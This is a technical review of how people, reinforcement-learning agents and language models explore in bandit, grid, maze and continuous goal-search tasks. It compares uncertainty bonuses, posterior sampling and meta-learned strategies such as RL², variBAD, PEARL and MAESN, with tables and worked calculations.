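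Suppose the two levers have equal estimated values and uncertainties of 3 and 1. With a bonus weight of 0.23, the player picks the more uncertain lever with probability $\Phi(0.23 \times 2)$, or about 68%, while posterior sampling picks it half the time. Posterior sampling makes choices more random as $TU$ grows. If lever 1 looks better by 2 points, a posterior sampler chooses it 92% of the time when both uncertainties are 1 ($TU = 1.41$), but only 74% of the time when they are 3 and 1 ($TU = 3.16$).

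The table compares the three strategies, with $w_1 = 0.5$ for the two that use it and $w_2 = 0.23$ for the bonus.

| Lead of lever 1 | Uncertainties of levers 1 and 2 | Fixed noise | Uncertainty bonus | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 84% | 93% | 74% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 84% | 71% | 74% |

In the last row, where the worse-looking lever is also the uncertain one, a bonus and posterior sampling predict almost the same behaviour. This situation is common in ordinary play because players pull good levers more often and so learn more about them. To tell the strategies apart, an experimenter has to create the rarer situations on purpose.

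### Testing people with safe and risky levers

Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, separated uncertainty-driven choices from noise by labelling each lever as safe, with the same payoff throughout a game, or risky, with variable payoffs. When one lever is risky and the other safe, swapping their positions reverses the sign of relative uncertainty ($RU$) and leaves total uncertainty ($TU$) unchanged, so an uncertainty bonus shifts the curve that links choice to value. When both levers are risky instead of both safe, $RU$ stays at zero and $TU$ grows, so posterior sampling makes the curve flatter.

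Their 31 participants showed a clear bias towards the risky lever. The curve was also flatter when both levers were risky, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (2018), Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects clearly with 116 participants.

They also scored versions of the regression by their improvement over a baseline. The value difference alone scored 0.245, adding the bonus raised this to 0.317, and adding $V/TU$ as well raised it to 0.332. On its own, $V/TU$ scored only 0.075, so pure posterior sampling describes people's choices much worse than plain noise does. The safe levers are probably part of the reason. After pulling each one once, an ideal learner is certain of both payoffs, so a posterior sampler would never again choose the worse one, but people occasionally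 do.

When $w_1$ and $w_3$ are both positive and $w_2$ is zero, Tomov and colleagues count the fit as posterior sampling, but by the derivation above it is a mixture of posterior sampling and fixed noise. A larger $w_3$ than $w_2$ does not mean that a player relies more on random exploration, because $w_2$ depends on the scale of the payoffs and $w_3$ does not. Multiplying every payoff by ten would shrink $w_1$ and $w_2$ to a tenth of their size and leave $w_3$ unchanged.

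### Memory-only agents with a limited budget

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, applied the regression to memory-only agents. They trained RL² on Gershman's ten-pull bandits with an added limit on the description length of its network, meaning the amount of information needed to store the weights. Training learns a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number, and the description length is the divergence of these curves from a fixed prior:

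$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{10} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) \le C.$$

A network with a small budget $C$ must use imprecise weights. Binz and Schulz varied the budget from 1 to 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), let each agent play, and fitted the three weights to its choices.

| Budget in nats | What the fitted weights show |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Fixed noise, with an average $w_1$ of 0.15 |
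| 100 to 1,000 | A growing posterior-sampling weight, and a little fixed noise (0.19) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | A posterior-sampling weight that keeps growing, and a small uncertainty bonus (0.23) |

A weight of 0.15 makes choices very noisy, because the agent then picks a lever that looks better by 2 points only 62% of the time. Uncertainty starts to affect the agents' choices only once the network has enough capacity to compute it, and directed exploration appears last. This result adds to the evidence that training on reward can teach an agent with a plain memory to use uncertainty. A belief-conditioned agent receives its uncertainty as an input, so it might develop a bonus with less capacity, and the two kinds of agent would be worth comparing.

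Binz and Schulz also fitted the agents to the choices of the 44 people in Gershman's study, tuning the budget and a rate of random errors for each person. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The limited agents scored 5,562.63, compared with 6,158.91 for the regression with all three weights, and best described the choices of 32 people.

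If the totals are sums over people, about 233 of the 596 points come from the regression having three fitted parameters and the limited agent two. The rest is a small difference in fit, with the limited agent giving people's actual choices an average probability of about 75% and the regression 73%. Only the networks had an error rate, but that cannot explain the whole advantage, because RL² without the limit had the same error rate and fitted people worse than the regression did.

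### Changing the number of choices left

The *horizon task* tests whether a player's preference for the less-known lever grows with the number of pulls left, which is the sign of planned exploration described earlier. The player first makes four forced choices, which fix the amount of evidence about each lever, and then has either one free choice or six. In some games the forced choices sample one lever once and the other three times. Because the evidence is the same in both conditions, a constant bonus could not make the player pick the less-sampled lever more often with six choices left than with one.

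Binz and Schulz trained limited agents on this task and told them which kind of game they were in. The agents did more directed and random exploration in longer games. A larger budget strengthened the longer horizon's effect on directed exploration but did not change its effect on random exploration. An earlier study of 147 people aged 12 to 28 had found the same pattern with increasing age. The match is only partial, since the budget's effect was about half as large as the effect of age. But the ten-pull regression alone could not have shown that a memory-only agent seeks more information when it has more time to use it.

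### When an incomplete model looks like noise

The regression treats any behavior its three terms do not capture as noise. For example, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes less drawn to an uncertain lever as fewer pulls remain, but the regression gives the bonus one weight for all ten pulls. Some early choices of the uncertain lever will then look random, and because uncertainty is also highest early on, the regression may attribute them to the $V/TU$ term.

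Zhang and colleagues show that such errors occur by fitting a softmax version of the regression, with an added term for repeating the previous choice, to simulated choices from standard bandit algorithms. One of these algorithms adds a bonus for uncertainty and always picks the option with the highest total, so it involves no randomness. Yet when they increased its bonus, the fitted weights made it look more random. The fits also showed a habit of repeating choices in all the algorithms, although none has a rule for doing so. They therefore interpret the weights as describing behaviour in terms of familiar strategies, not as describing the mechanism that produced it.

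The posterior-sampling weight in Binz and Schulz's agents should be interpreted with the same caution. RL² trains agents towards an optimal policy that needs no randomness except to break ties, so it would be odd if agents with larger budgets moved towards posterior sampling. More likely, they choose almost deterministically when the evidence is clear and explore according to a plan that the regression can't represent.

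Poor learning can also be mistaken for exploration. Binz and Schulz trained limited agents on bandits resembling the Iowa Gambling Task. Two levers pay 100 points per pull but carry occasional penalties, so they lose 25 points per pull on average. The other two pay 50 and gain 25 on average after penalties. Agents with small budgets kept choosing the losing levers, which Binz and Schulz attribute to the constant payoff being easier to learn than the irregular penalty. An analyst who assumed ideal learning would count these pulls as exploration, even though the agents had misjudged the levers.

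Even in large datasets, it is still unclear how much of the variability in people's choices is truly random. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled the choices of 1,392 people on the horizon task and trained seven kinds of neural network to predict them. If the extra variability in long games came from a pattern that simple models miss, the networks should have been able to predict it. They fit the choices better overall than the traditional model. But even when given each player's identity, they predicted 81.9% of first free choices in short games and 75.9% in long ones. That 6.0-point gap was almost the same as the traditional model's gap of 6.1 points when fitted person by person. Luo and colleagues note that this does not prove true randomness, since unrecorded factors such as attention, gaze or boredom could drive choices.

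This is easier to test in artificial agents. An experimenter can give a network the same history twice, varying only the remaining time, and compare its action probabilities. For a trained agent, the regression is therefore most useful for summarizing many choices, alongside reading its probabilities directly.

### When the best plan is not to explore

An agent may also explore very little because exploring would not pay. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when this happens in a bandit where one lever always pays 0. The other lever's average payoff $\mu$ varies between tasks around a mean of −1, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and single payoffs vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. If the agent pulls the unknown lever $n$ times and then commits to whichever lever looks better, its expected total over $T$ pulls is

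$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the $n$ pulls. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average, and the second term is what the agent gains by switching when the unknown lever looks good.

Suppose payoffs have so little noise that one pull reveals $\mu$. With $\sigma_p = 1$, the unknown lever beats the safe one in 16% of tasks, and switching in those tasks adds 0.083 per remaining pull, averaged over all tasks. One exploratory pull therefore raises the expected total payoff only if the game lasts at least 14 pulls. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, the unknown lever is better in only 2.3% of tasks, and the game must last at least 237 pulls. Noisier payoffs raise the threshold further, because the agent needs more exploratory pulls before it knows enough to switch.

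Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents across many values of $\sigma_p$, $\sigma_l$ and $T$. To count exploratory pulls, they tested the agents on bandits where the unknown lever always averaged −1. The agents explored roughly where exploration is optimal in theory and otherwise chose the safe lever every time, even when the unknown one happened to be better. An agent that never explores may therefore have learned the right strategy for its task distribution, and a belief-conditioned agent trained on the same tasks should behave the same way. Comparing the two requires trials long enough for exploration to increase total reward.

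The boundary between exploring and not exploring is sharp, and training near it is unreliable. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on one setting just inside the region where exploring is better. Some never tried the unknown lever, while others explored and learned. The two strategies earn nearly the same return there, so training can settle on either. Studies that report only a mean return over a few runs can therefore miss that some agents explore and others don't.

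The same dependence on time appeared in a 6×6 grid. A small reward always sat in the same place, a medium one lay in one of 5 cells, and a large one lay in one of 11 cells at the far edges. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner. Agents trained on short trials walked back and forth to the small reward, and with more steps they searched first for the medium reward and then for the large one. They did poorly when tested with much more or less time than they had in training. If an agent knows how much time is left but doesn't adjust its search to a new trial length, that suggests it has learned a strategy for one length rather than a general rule for valuing information.

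### Recent applications, and the obstacles in mazes and robots

Since Binz and Schulz, this kind of analysis seems to have been applied mainly to people and language models, and no published study appears to have fitted the regression to variBAD and RL² side by side. Zhang and colleagues compared language models with people on two bandit tasks. On the two-armed task, models that answered immediately chose more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration. Prompting them to think first, or switching on their built-in reasoning, made them less random and generally more inclined to try uncertain arms, in some cases more than people were.

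On a harder game, with four levers whose payoffs drifted over 300 pulls, reasoning helped less. The models still gave uncertainty much less weight than people did, and some gave it negative weight, meaning they avoided uncertain levers. In some conditions the models lost about as much reward as people did, so similar scores again came from different ways of exploring. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

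*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) applies the idea beyond bandits, to a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Its regression uses each element's uncertainty and empowerment, meaning how many further possibilities the element opens up, to predict which elements a model picks. Most models gave almost no weight to empowerment, but OpenAI's o1 gave it more than people did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also raised the measured weight on uncertainty, possibly because random picks land more often on elements the model has seldom used. If so, the regression counts added noise as directed exploration, the reverse of the error in the bandit fits.

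The inputs to the regression are harder to compute in a maze than in a bandit task. Each bandit lever has its own payoff and its own uncertainty, and a short formula updates both. The value of a step in a maze depends on everything the agent might do afterwards, so computing $V$ for each step means solving the Bayes-adaptive problem. The uncertainty belongs to whole regions that several different steps can lead to, so no step has an uncertainty of its own.

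*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) fitted complete reinforcement-learning models to the behaviour of people moving through an environment with an unknown number of states and three goals. Each model had a different internal reward, such as for reaching new states or informative states. The novelty-seeking model fitted best. This approach can rank the candidate models but cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty on a single choice.

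An agent's choices in a maze can also be random for reasons unrelated to exploration. When two routes to a goal are equally short, an agent loses nothing by choosing between them at random, and Lange and Sprekeler's agents did so. Measuring randomness at every step would count these choices as exploration. Mazes also offer few informative decisions. A 15-step episode may contain only one real choice between a known and an unknown region, and on the 5×5 grid the agent is always equally uncertain about every unsearched candidate.

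Simulated robot tasks add continuous actions. A robot sets the force at each joint many times a second, and small random changes in force mostly cancel out before they affect where it goes. The choice that matters, such as which of two places to visit first, spans many of these actions, and the experimenter has to define it. Binz and Schulz leave grid worlds to future work.

The horizon task suggests a design that would avoid most of these problems. An experimenter could build a maze with two equally distant rooms, lead the agent through a fixed number of visits to each, and then let it choose with either one or six visits left. Every agent would face the same evidence, the outcome would be a single choice between two rooms, and the same layout would work for a walking robot.

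## Exploration learned from reward and memory alone

Binz and Schulz's limited-budget agents learned from reward alone to use uncertainty on bandits. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried the same idea with a much larger network on bandits and grids. Their agent has no part that represents a belief and earns no bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. They expected it to explore anyway if three conditions held: the same task recurs over many episodes, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits an action with rewards from later episodes.

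### A transformer trained on random play

The agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, with small sets of trainable weights called adapters added to it. It reads up to the last 1,024 tokens of the record of actions, observations and rewards, and estimates the value of each action. Training uses Q-learning, which moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. All the training data come from random play that Rentschler and Roberts recorded in advance.

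The bandit has three levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and an episode is a single pull. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid to a goal without stepping into a hole, and reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. After each episode a new task begins with probability $1/n$, so a task lasts $n$ episodes on average. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 1 is an oracle that knows the task.

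| Mean episodes per task | Bandit, agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 ± 0.055 | 0.614 ± 0.017 | 0.670 ± 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.509 ± 0.064 | 0.339 ± 0.019 | 0.441 ± 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.325 ± 0.082 | 0.092 ± 0.025 | 0.254 ± 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.043 ± 0.130 | −0.066 ± 0.041 | −0.050 ± 0.004 |

Shrinking the context window, with a mean of 30 episodes per task, also lowers the score:

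| Context window in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 ± 0.055 | 0.670 ± 0.074 |
| 256 | 0.792 ± 0.054 | 0.120 ± 0.056 |
| 128 | 0.574 ± 0.062 | 0.047 ± 0.026 |
| 64 | 0.547 ± 0.060 | −0.001 ± 0.033 |
| 32 | −0.052 ± 0.099 | not reported |

The grid needs a longer memory because each episode takes many steps. In the bandit, a memory of 256 tokens did slightly better than one of 1,024, though the margins of error overlap. A longer memory may hold more play from earlier tasks, which no longer helps.

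Rentschler and Roberts use total reward as their main measure of exploration, but these declines would appear in any agent that learns from experience. If a bandit task lasts one pull, even a Bayes-optimal agent scores 0. The tables therefore show that the agent uses what it has seen, but they provide little evidence about how it decides what to try.

Beating Thompson sampling is also not a strong sign of good exploration in such short games, where, as Duan and colleagues suggested for RL², stopping exploration early can be the better strategy. The three-episode row is small enough to check by hand. If each lever's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the test lasts exactly three pulls, Thompson sampling scores 0.106, close to the reported 0.092. The Bayes-optimal policy scores 0.278, which is within the agent's margin of error. That policy stays with a lever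 that has just paid and moves to an untried one if the first pull fails. A greedy agent, which always pulls the lever with the highest estimated payoff, does the same.

Exploring less can also bring higher rewards in longer games. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared strategies on bandits with five levers and continuous rewards. Over 50 pulls, a purely greedy player averaged a reward of 0.91 per pull, while Thompson sampling averaged 0.77. But in 25% of its runs, the greedy player never chose the best lever after pull 50, which never happened with Thompson sampling. By 300 pulls, their averages were almost equal (1.01 for the greedy player and 1.00 for Thompson sampling).

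A Bayes-optimal baseline is feasible here even for 30 pulls. With three levers, there are fewer than two million possible combinations of success and failure counts, so a computer can find the best policy exactly. Rentschler and Roberts include no such baseline. They also include no belief-conditioned agent, so their study can't show whether an explicit belief would have improved the search.

The scores are harder to interpret because Rentschler and Roberts fill the agent's context with random play before each test and do not specify whether that play comes from the task under test. If it does, the agent has some information about the task before its first choice, without having explored to get it.

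### When only the current episode counts

In the main experiments, a reward one episode later counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one. Rentschler and Roberts also trained agents with this factor set to 0. In the bandit, such an agent learns only to predict the payoff of the next pull, so training doesn't credit a pull for the information it provides. The bandit agent still did about as well as it did with a factor of 0.9, although they had expected exploration to disappear.

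One proposed explanation for this exploration is "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A network normally estimates each action's average payoff, and always choosing the action with the highest estimate is greedy. However, a transformer's estimates can also vary with irrelevant details of a long context. If they vary roughly as much as the true payoffs might, each estimate acts like a random draw from a belief about that payoff, and choosing the highest draw amounts to Thompson sampling.

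The evidence is indirect. Rentschler and Roberts ran many trials on the same levers, each starting from different random play, and measured how much the choices varied across trials. They varied a lot at first and less as experience accumulated, but a greedy agent with accurate averages would produce the same pattern. Different starting records and lucky payoffs would send it to different levers at first, and most trials would later settle on a good one. A greedy agent also tries alternatives without any randomness, because a lever that keeps failing soon looks worse than an untried one.

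Rentschler and Roberts did not test a more specific prediction of Thompson sampling, that the agent should choose each lever with the probability that it is the best. For example, after one success on the first lever and no pulls of the others, Thompson sampling repeats that lever half the time, while a greedy agent always repeats it. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer gives reason for caution because it failed Chen, Du and colleagues' tests for posterior sampling despite similar scores. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

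In Frozen Lake, removing credit across episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408 ± 0.089. The architecture, the kind of training data and the test were the same, so this change caused the drop. The drop is the best evidence in the study that some of the agent's actions serve later episodes. A score of 0.408 is not surprising, because the agent still gets credit for steps that lead to the goal within an episode, and its memory still holds the route when the next episode begins.

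### How orderly the search in the grid is

Rentschler and Roberts report that the agent closes 55.2% of the gap between random and oracle play in Frozen Lake, but their tables give 0.670 for the same settings on the same scale, without explaining the difference. Either way, the agent falls well short of the oracle. Without a Bayes-optimal baseline, it is unclear how much of that shortfall is unavoidable.

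They also mapped where the agent spent its time in one grid, over ten trials. Adding up the cells of their maps gives these shares:

| | Episodes 1–3 | Episodes 4–7 | Episodes 8–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start cell and the cell below it | 85.0% | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| Holes | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Other safe cells, without the goal | 5.8% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

The agent clearly learns to avoid the holes, and its visits spread outward from the start. But its late episodes are far from efficient. It spends 73% of its time in the first two cells, while an agent following the shortest route, which takes five moves, would spend a third of its time there. The goal cell accounts for only 2.1% of the late time steps. These shares overstate how often the agent fails, because stalled episodes last longer than successful ones. If stalled episodes ran for 100 steps, for instance, a 2.1% share would mean that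 about 70% of late episodes reached the goal.

Rentschler and Roberts report that some runs never find the goal, while others find it early by chance and then stop exploring. In the worst cases the agent keeps walking into walls. Stopping after an early success can be sensible, but hitting the same wall again teaches the agent nothing, so it does not fit structured exploration. The training data may be partly responsible, since random play seldom gets far from the start and contains few examples of methodical search. The maps combine ten trials, so they cannot show whether an individual run returned to places it had already ruled out.

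### Where reward alone fails, and what retrying adds

Random training data has the advantage of showing the network what every action leads to, even actions its own policy would never choose. Agents that learn from their own play can lose this information. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) includes "deceptive" tasks, where exploring means giving up immediate reward. On the deceptive bandits, RL², variBAD and HyperX, the follow-up to variBAD, all learned to explore as little as possible. In a navigation task called Dark Treasure Room, RL² and variBAD rarely moved and earned almost nothing, while an agent that explored first and exploited afterwards earned ten times as much over ten episodes. When exploring didn't require giving up immediate reward, RL² and variBAD moved about and earned reasonable rewards. variBAD failed on the deceptive tasks despite its explicit belief, because an agent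 can represent what it doesn't know and still never learn that finding out would increase its reward.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, change what counts as reward. They score a policy by the best of several tries instead of the average result of one. Suppose that lever 1 pays 1 and lever 2 pays 0 with probability 0.75, and the payoffs are the other way round otherwise. With one try, the best policy always picks lever 1. With two tries, repeating a lever gains nothing, and a policy that picks lever 1 with probability $p$ scores

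$$0.75\,\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] + 0.25\,\big[1-p^2\big].$$

This is highest at $p = 0.75$, which is the probability that lever 1 is better, so here the objective reproduces posterior sampling. With three tries, the best $p$ falls to 0.63.

On bandits with ten levers and 1,000 pulls, where the agent keeps an exact belief, the method's regret was comparable to Thompson sampling's. In video games it has no such belief and relies on the instability of the network that estimates action values. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it reached 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 11.85% for the best agent with a bonus for randomness and 9.31% for agents without one. Nishimori and colleagues judge that its behaviour in these games looked more like random variation than coherent information-gathering. The agent also learns a single game instead of meta-training on many, so it explores during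 training.

### Language models trained across episodes

Several groups have recently meta-trained language models to improve over repeated attempts at the same task, and most judge exploration by its results. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on trials of up to three episodes. After a failure the model writes a reflection, which it reads in the next attempt. Their success rates within one and two attempts allow a simple calculation, the share of first-attempt failures that the agent solves on its second attempt:

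| Task | Trained across episodes | Best agent trained on single episodes |
|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 40% | 6% |
| Webshop (a simulated online shop) | 52% | 5% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 17% | 3% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agent trained across episodes did worse on the first attempt (44.1% against 52.0% in MineSweeper), which is consistent with giving up some early reward for information. But an agent that simply varies its attempts will also succeed more often when it retries. The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so a gain there must come from trying a different plan rather than discovering a hidden layout.

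Jiang and colleagues measure exploration as the diversity of an agent's attempts at the same problem. Training across episodes preserved more diversity than training on single episodes. The untrained model was the most diverse but solved very few tasks, so diversity alone does not show that exploration is structured. The variation between tasks in the best weight on later episodes is more informative. This weight was about 0.9 in MineSweeper, where hidden cells make early information valuable, and 0.6 in the other two tasks.

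In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train an agent to answer questions with a search engine. When they removed credit across episodes, average accuracy over seven question sets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, close to the 43.5% of an agent trained on single episodes. Credit for later episodes mattered, as in Frozen Lake, but the only direct sign of exploration is that the agent searched more often. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for improving from one episode to the next, and these rewards add up to the reward of the last episode. They describe the result as strategic exploration but support this with success rates.

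In their bandit study, Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on reward over 50 pulls. At every step, they gave the model each lever's average payoff and number of pulls, which is most of the information it needed to form a belief about each lever. Training raised the reward but also made the model greedier. In only three of 64 runs (4.7%), the trained model never returned to the best lever after pull 150, while the untrained model and Thompson sampling always did. In its written reasoning, the model mostly compared average payoffs.

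### Measuring coverage directly

Measuring coverage can show differences in exploration that success rates miss. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the places, objects and possible actions in a text-based environment, lets a model explore for up to 100 steps without a task, and measures the share it discovers. Ordinary reward training on single episodes reduced Qwen3-4B's share from 28.5% to 18.8%. This was not meta-training, but the result agrees with the first condition of Rentschler and Roberts: if training never reuses what an agent finds out, reward gives it no reason to explore. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without any of this training, discovered 89.5%.

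In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the measurements needed for memory-only agents. Their agent has a memory that keeps learning during an episode and a summary of each past episode, and it trains on reward alone. They tested it against two transformer agents, ECET and TrMRL, in mazes that give reward only at the goal. Overlap here is the similarity between the areas an agent visits in consecutive episodes, where 1 means identical.

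| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Steps to the goal or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

TrMRL covered the same ground in every episode, while METTA searched more widely and reached the goal sooner. METTA's overlap of 0.792 is still high, although an agent that has found the goal should retrace its route. Without a random agent for comparison, some of the difference in overlap could be noise. Najar and colleagues also trained variBAD on these mazes. Its success rate improved more slowly than METTA's, but they give no coverage or overlap figures for it.

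## Finding a hidden goal on a semicircle

In grids and mazes the agent picks from a few moves at each step, whereas a simulated robot moves continuously. In the simplest continuous task that still requires a search, a point robot looks for a goal on a semicircle. The goal lies at a random place on an arc of radius 1.0, and the robot earns reward only within 0.2 of it. The robot is a dot that moves where it steers, so it has no gait to learn and its score depends mostly on how it searches.

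### The best route

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, use trials of two 60-step episodes. The robot can move up to 0.1 along each axis per step, and it earns 1 for every step it spends within 0.2 of the goal. Suppose it starts at the centre of the semicircle. Every point on the arc is then equally far away, so the robot can start its search at one end without walking any farther, and from there it never has to double back. Walking out and sweeping the full arc covers a distance of 1 + π, or about 4.14, which takes at most 42 steps. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore sweeps the arc, always finds the goal in the first episode, and stays there. It can save a few steps by keeping slightly inside the arc, because it only has to pass within 0.2 of each possible goal. In the second episode it walks straight to the goal.

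A robot that picks one point on the arc and walks straight to it checks much less of the arc. A straight line from the centre comes within a distance $r$ of every goal that lies within $\arcsin r$ of the line's direction. For $r = 0.2$, that is 11.5° on either side, or 23° of the 180° arc. Some experiments also use a reward radius of 0.8, which widens the range to 106° and makes the task much easier. The table assumes every episode is long enough for a full sweep.

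| | Reward within 0.2 | Reward within 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the arc that one straight walk checks | 13% | 59% |
| Chance that a walk to a random point finds the goal | 12% | 50% |
| Average episodes needed, walking to a fresh random point each time | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Average episodes needed if the walks overlap as little as possible | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Episodes needed by a sweep | 1 | 1 |

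Exact posterior sampling falls between the third and fourth rows. It never aims at a point it has ruled out, but the strips it checks still overlap.

### A random choice that lasts a whole episode

A robot that explores with new random noise at every step rarely reaches the arc. If it moves 0.1 in a new random direction each time, its typical distance from the start after 60 steps is $0.1\sqrt{60}$, or about 0.77. A robot that keeps its direction reaches the arc in 10 steps. Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, describe a policy with per-step noise as one that "changes its mind" at every step about what to explore.

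Their remedy, MAESN (model agnostic exploration with structured noise), gives the policy an extra input $z$, a short random vector that the agent draws at the start of an episode and keeps until the end. The policy learns to turn different values of $z$ into different coherent behaviours, such as walking to different places. The noise is structured because one random draw shapes behaviour for the whole episode.

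Each training task $i$ has its own bell curve for $z$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Training maximises the reward that the agent earns after one adjustment of that curve:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\mu_i,\,\sigma_i}\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i',\,\sigma_i')}\big[R_i\big] \;-\; \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $R_i$ is the total reward in task $i$, and $\mu_i'$ and $\sigma_i'$ are the values of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ after one gradient step to increase reward. The KL term keeps the distributions before that step close to a standard normal, so the agent can start any new task from a standard normal. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

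Gupta and colleagues tested MAESN on a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand that pushes blocks, giving reward only near the target. MAESN adapted better than RL² on all three, and on the four-legged robot no other method adapted effectively. When they held $z$ at one value across episodes, the four-legged robot's paths covered a much narrower area, so most of the variety in its paths came from $z$.

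They also argue that exploration depends critically on randomness, and that memory-only agents behave too predictably to explore well. The semicircle is a counterexample, since the best search there involves no randomness. Randomness mainly helps agents that cannot plan around their earlier failures, and MAESN largely cannot. If every episode so far has missed the goal and earned the same low reward, the adjustment to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is zero on average, and the next draw comes from much the same distribution. The third row of the table shows this case.

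PEARL improves on this by keeping a belief. In Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, an encoder network turns each recorded step $c_n$ (a state, action, reward and next state) into a bell curve over $z$, and the belief is the product of these curves:

$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi(z \mid c_n)$$

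The product does not depend on the order of the steps, which is correct when the task stays the same. In the first episode the agent draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution. After each episode it adds the new steps to its record, recomputes the belief, and draws a new $z$ from it. Unlike MAESN, it can therefore learn from a failed walk without computing a gradient.

Rakelly and colleagues trained PEARL on 100 goals on the semicircle and tested it on 100 others. It began to adapt after five episodes on average, and it reached a higher final return than MAESN with about a hundredth of the training steps. Five episodes is close to what we would expect, based on the table, from an agent that checks one place per episode at the smaller radius. However, the result depends on the dense reward used to train both methods, which reveals the distance to the goal from anywhere. They received the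 sparse reward only at test.

### Coherent movement that cannot change course

Suppose PEARL draws a value of $z$ that sends the robot to the middle of the arc. In a 60-step episode, the robot arrives after about ten steps, finds no goal, and has fifty steps left. The policy's only information about the task is $z$, which stays the same, so the failed search affects its behaviour only at the next draw. Exploration is therefore structured in time, because successive steps serve one purpose, but it does not adapt within the episode.

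Drawing a new $z$ after every step would not solve this. While the belief is wide, successive draws would point to different parts of the arc, and the robot would dither as it does with per-step noise. Dorfman and colleagues think that updating PEARL's belief at every step would help in a task where a robot must correct for an unknown wind, because each step reveals the wind. They do not expect it to help when reward is sparse. variBAD's policy receives the belief itself, so the robot can hold its course along the arc while its belief changes and stop as soon as it finds the goal.

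The shape of PEARL's belief probably also limits it. If the agent walks to the middle of the arc and finds nothing, the goal must lie in one of two separate stretches, but PEARL's belief is a product of bell curves, which is always a bell curve with one peak. To represent "either side, but not the middle" with such a curve, the network would have to arrange the values of $z$ very conveniently. variBAD's belief is also a bell curve, but its policy takes the means and variances as input and can learn what each combination implies.

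Rakelly and colleagues tested whether PEARL needs its uncertainty by replacing the distribution over $z$ with a single value. The altered agent had only per-step noise to explore with, and it failed to solve the semicircle. This shows that PEARL's exploration comes from its random draws of $z$. An agent of another design may not need a distribution, because a recurrent agent trained on the reward of a whole trial can learn a sweep directly.

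### Thirty episodes with one goal

Zintgraf and colleagues compared variBAD, RL² and PEARL by letting each agent play 30 episodes with the same goal, although they had trained variBAD and RL² to perform well over only three. VariBAD and RL² adapted quickly. PEARL took many more episodes, and its lag in the first few reflects how it searches. RL² became less stable than variBAD as the trial went on, but as on the 5×5 grid, this late instability has more to do with memory than with search.

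Zintgraf and colleagues also show the paths of one variBAD agent and one PEARL agent. variBAD covers the possible goal positions within an episode, while PEARL tries one position at a time. They picked goals at the end of the arc for these pictures, which they had found the hardest. Such goals are especially hard for posterior sampling, because a straight walk to a random point finds a goal at the very end only 6% of the time. That is half as often as for a goal in the middle, since the robot can approach the end from only one side. The pictures correctly show how the strategies differ, but probably exaggerate the typical difference in speed.

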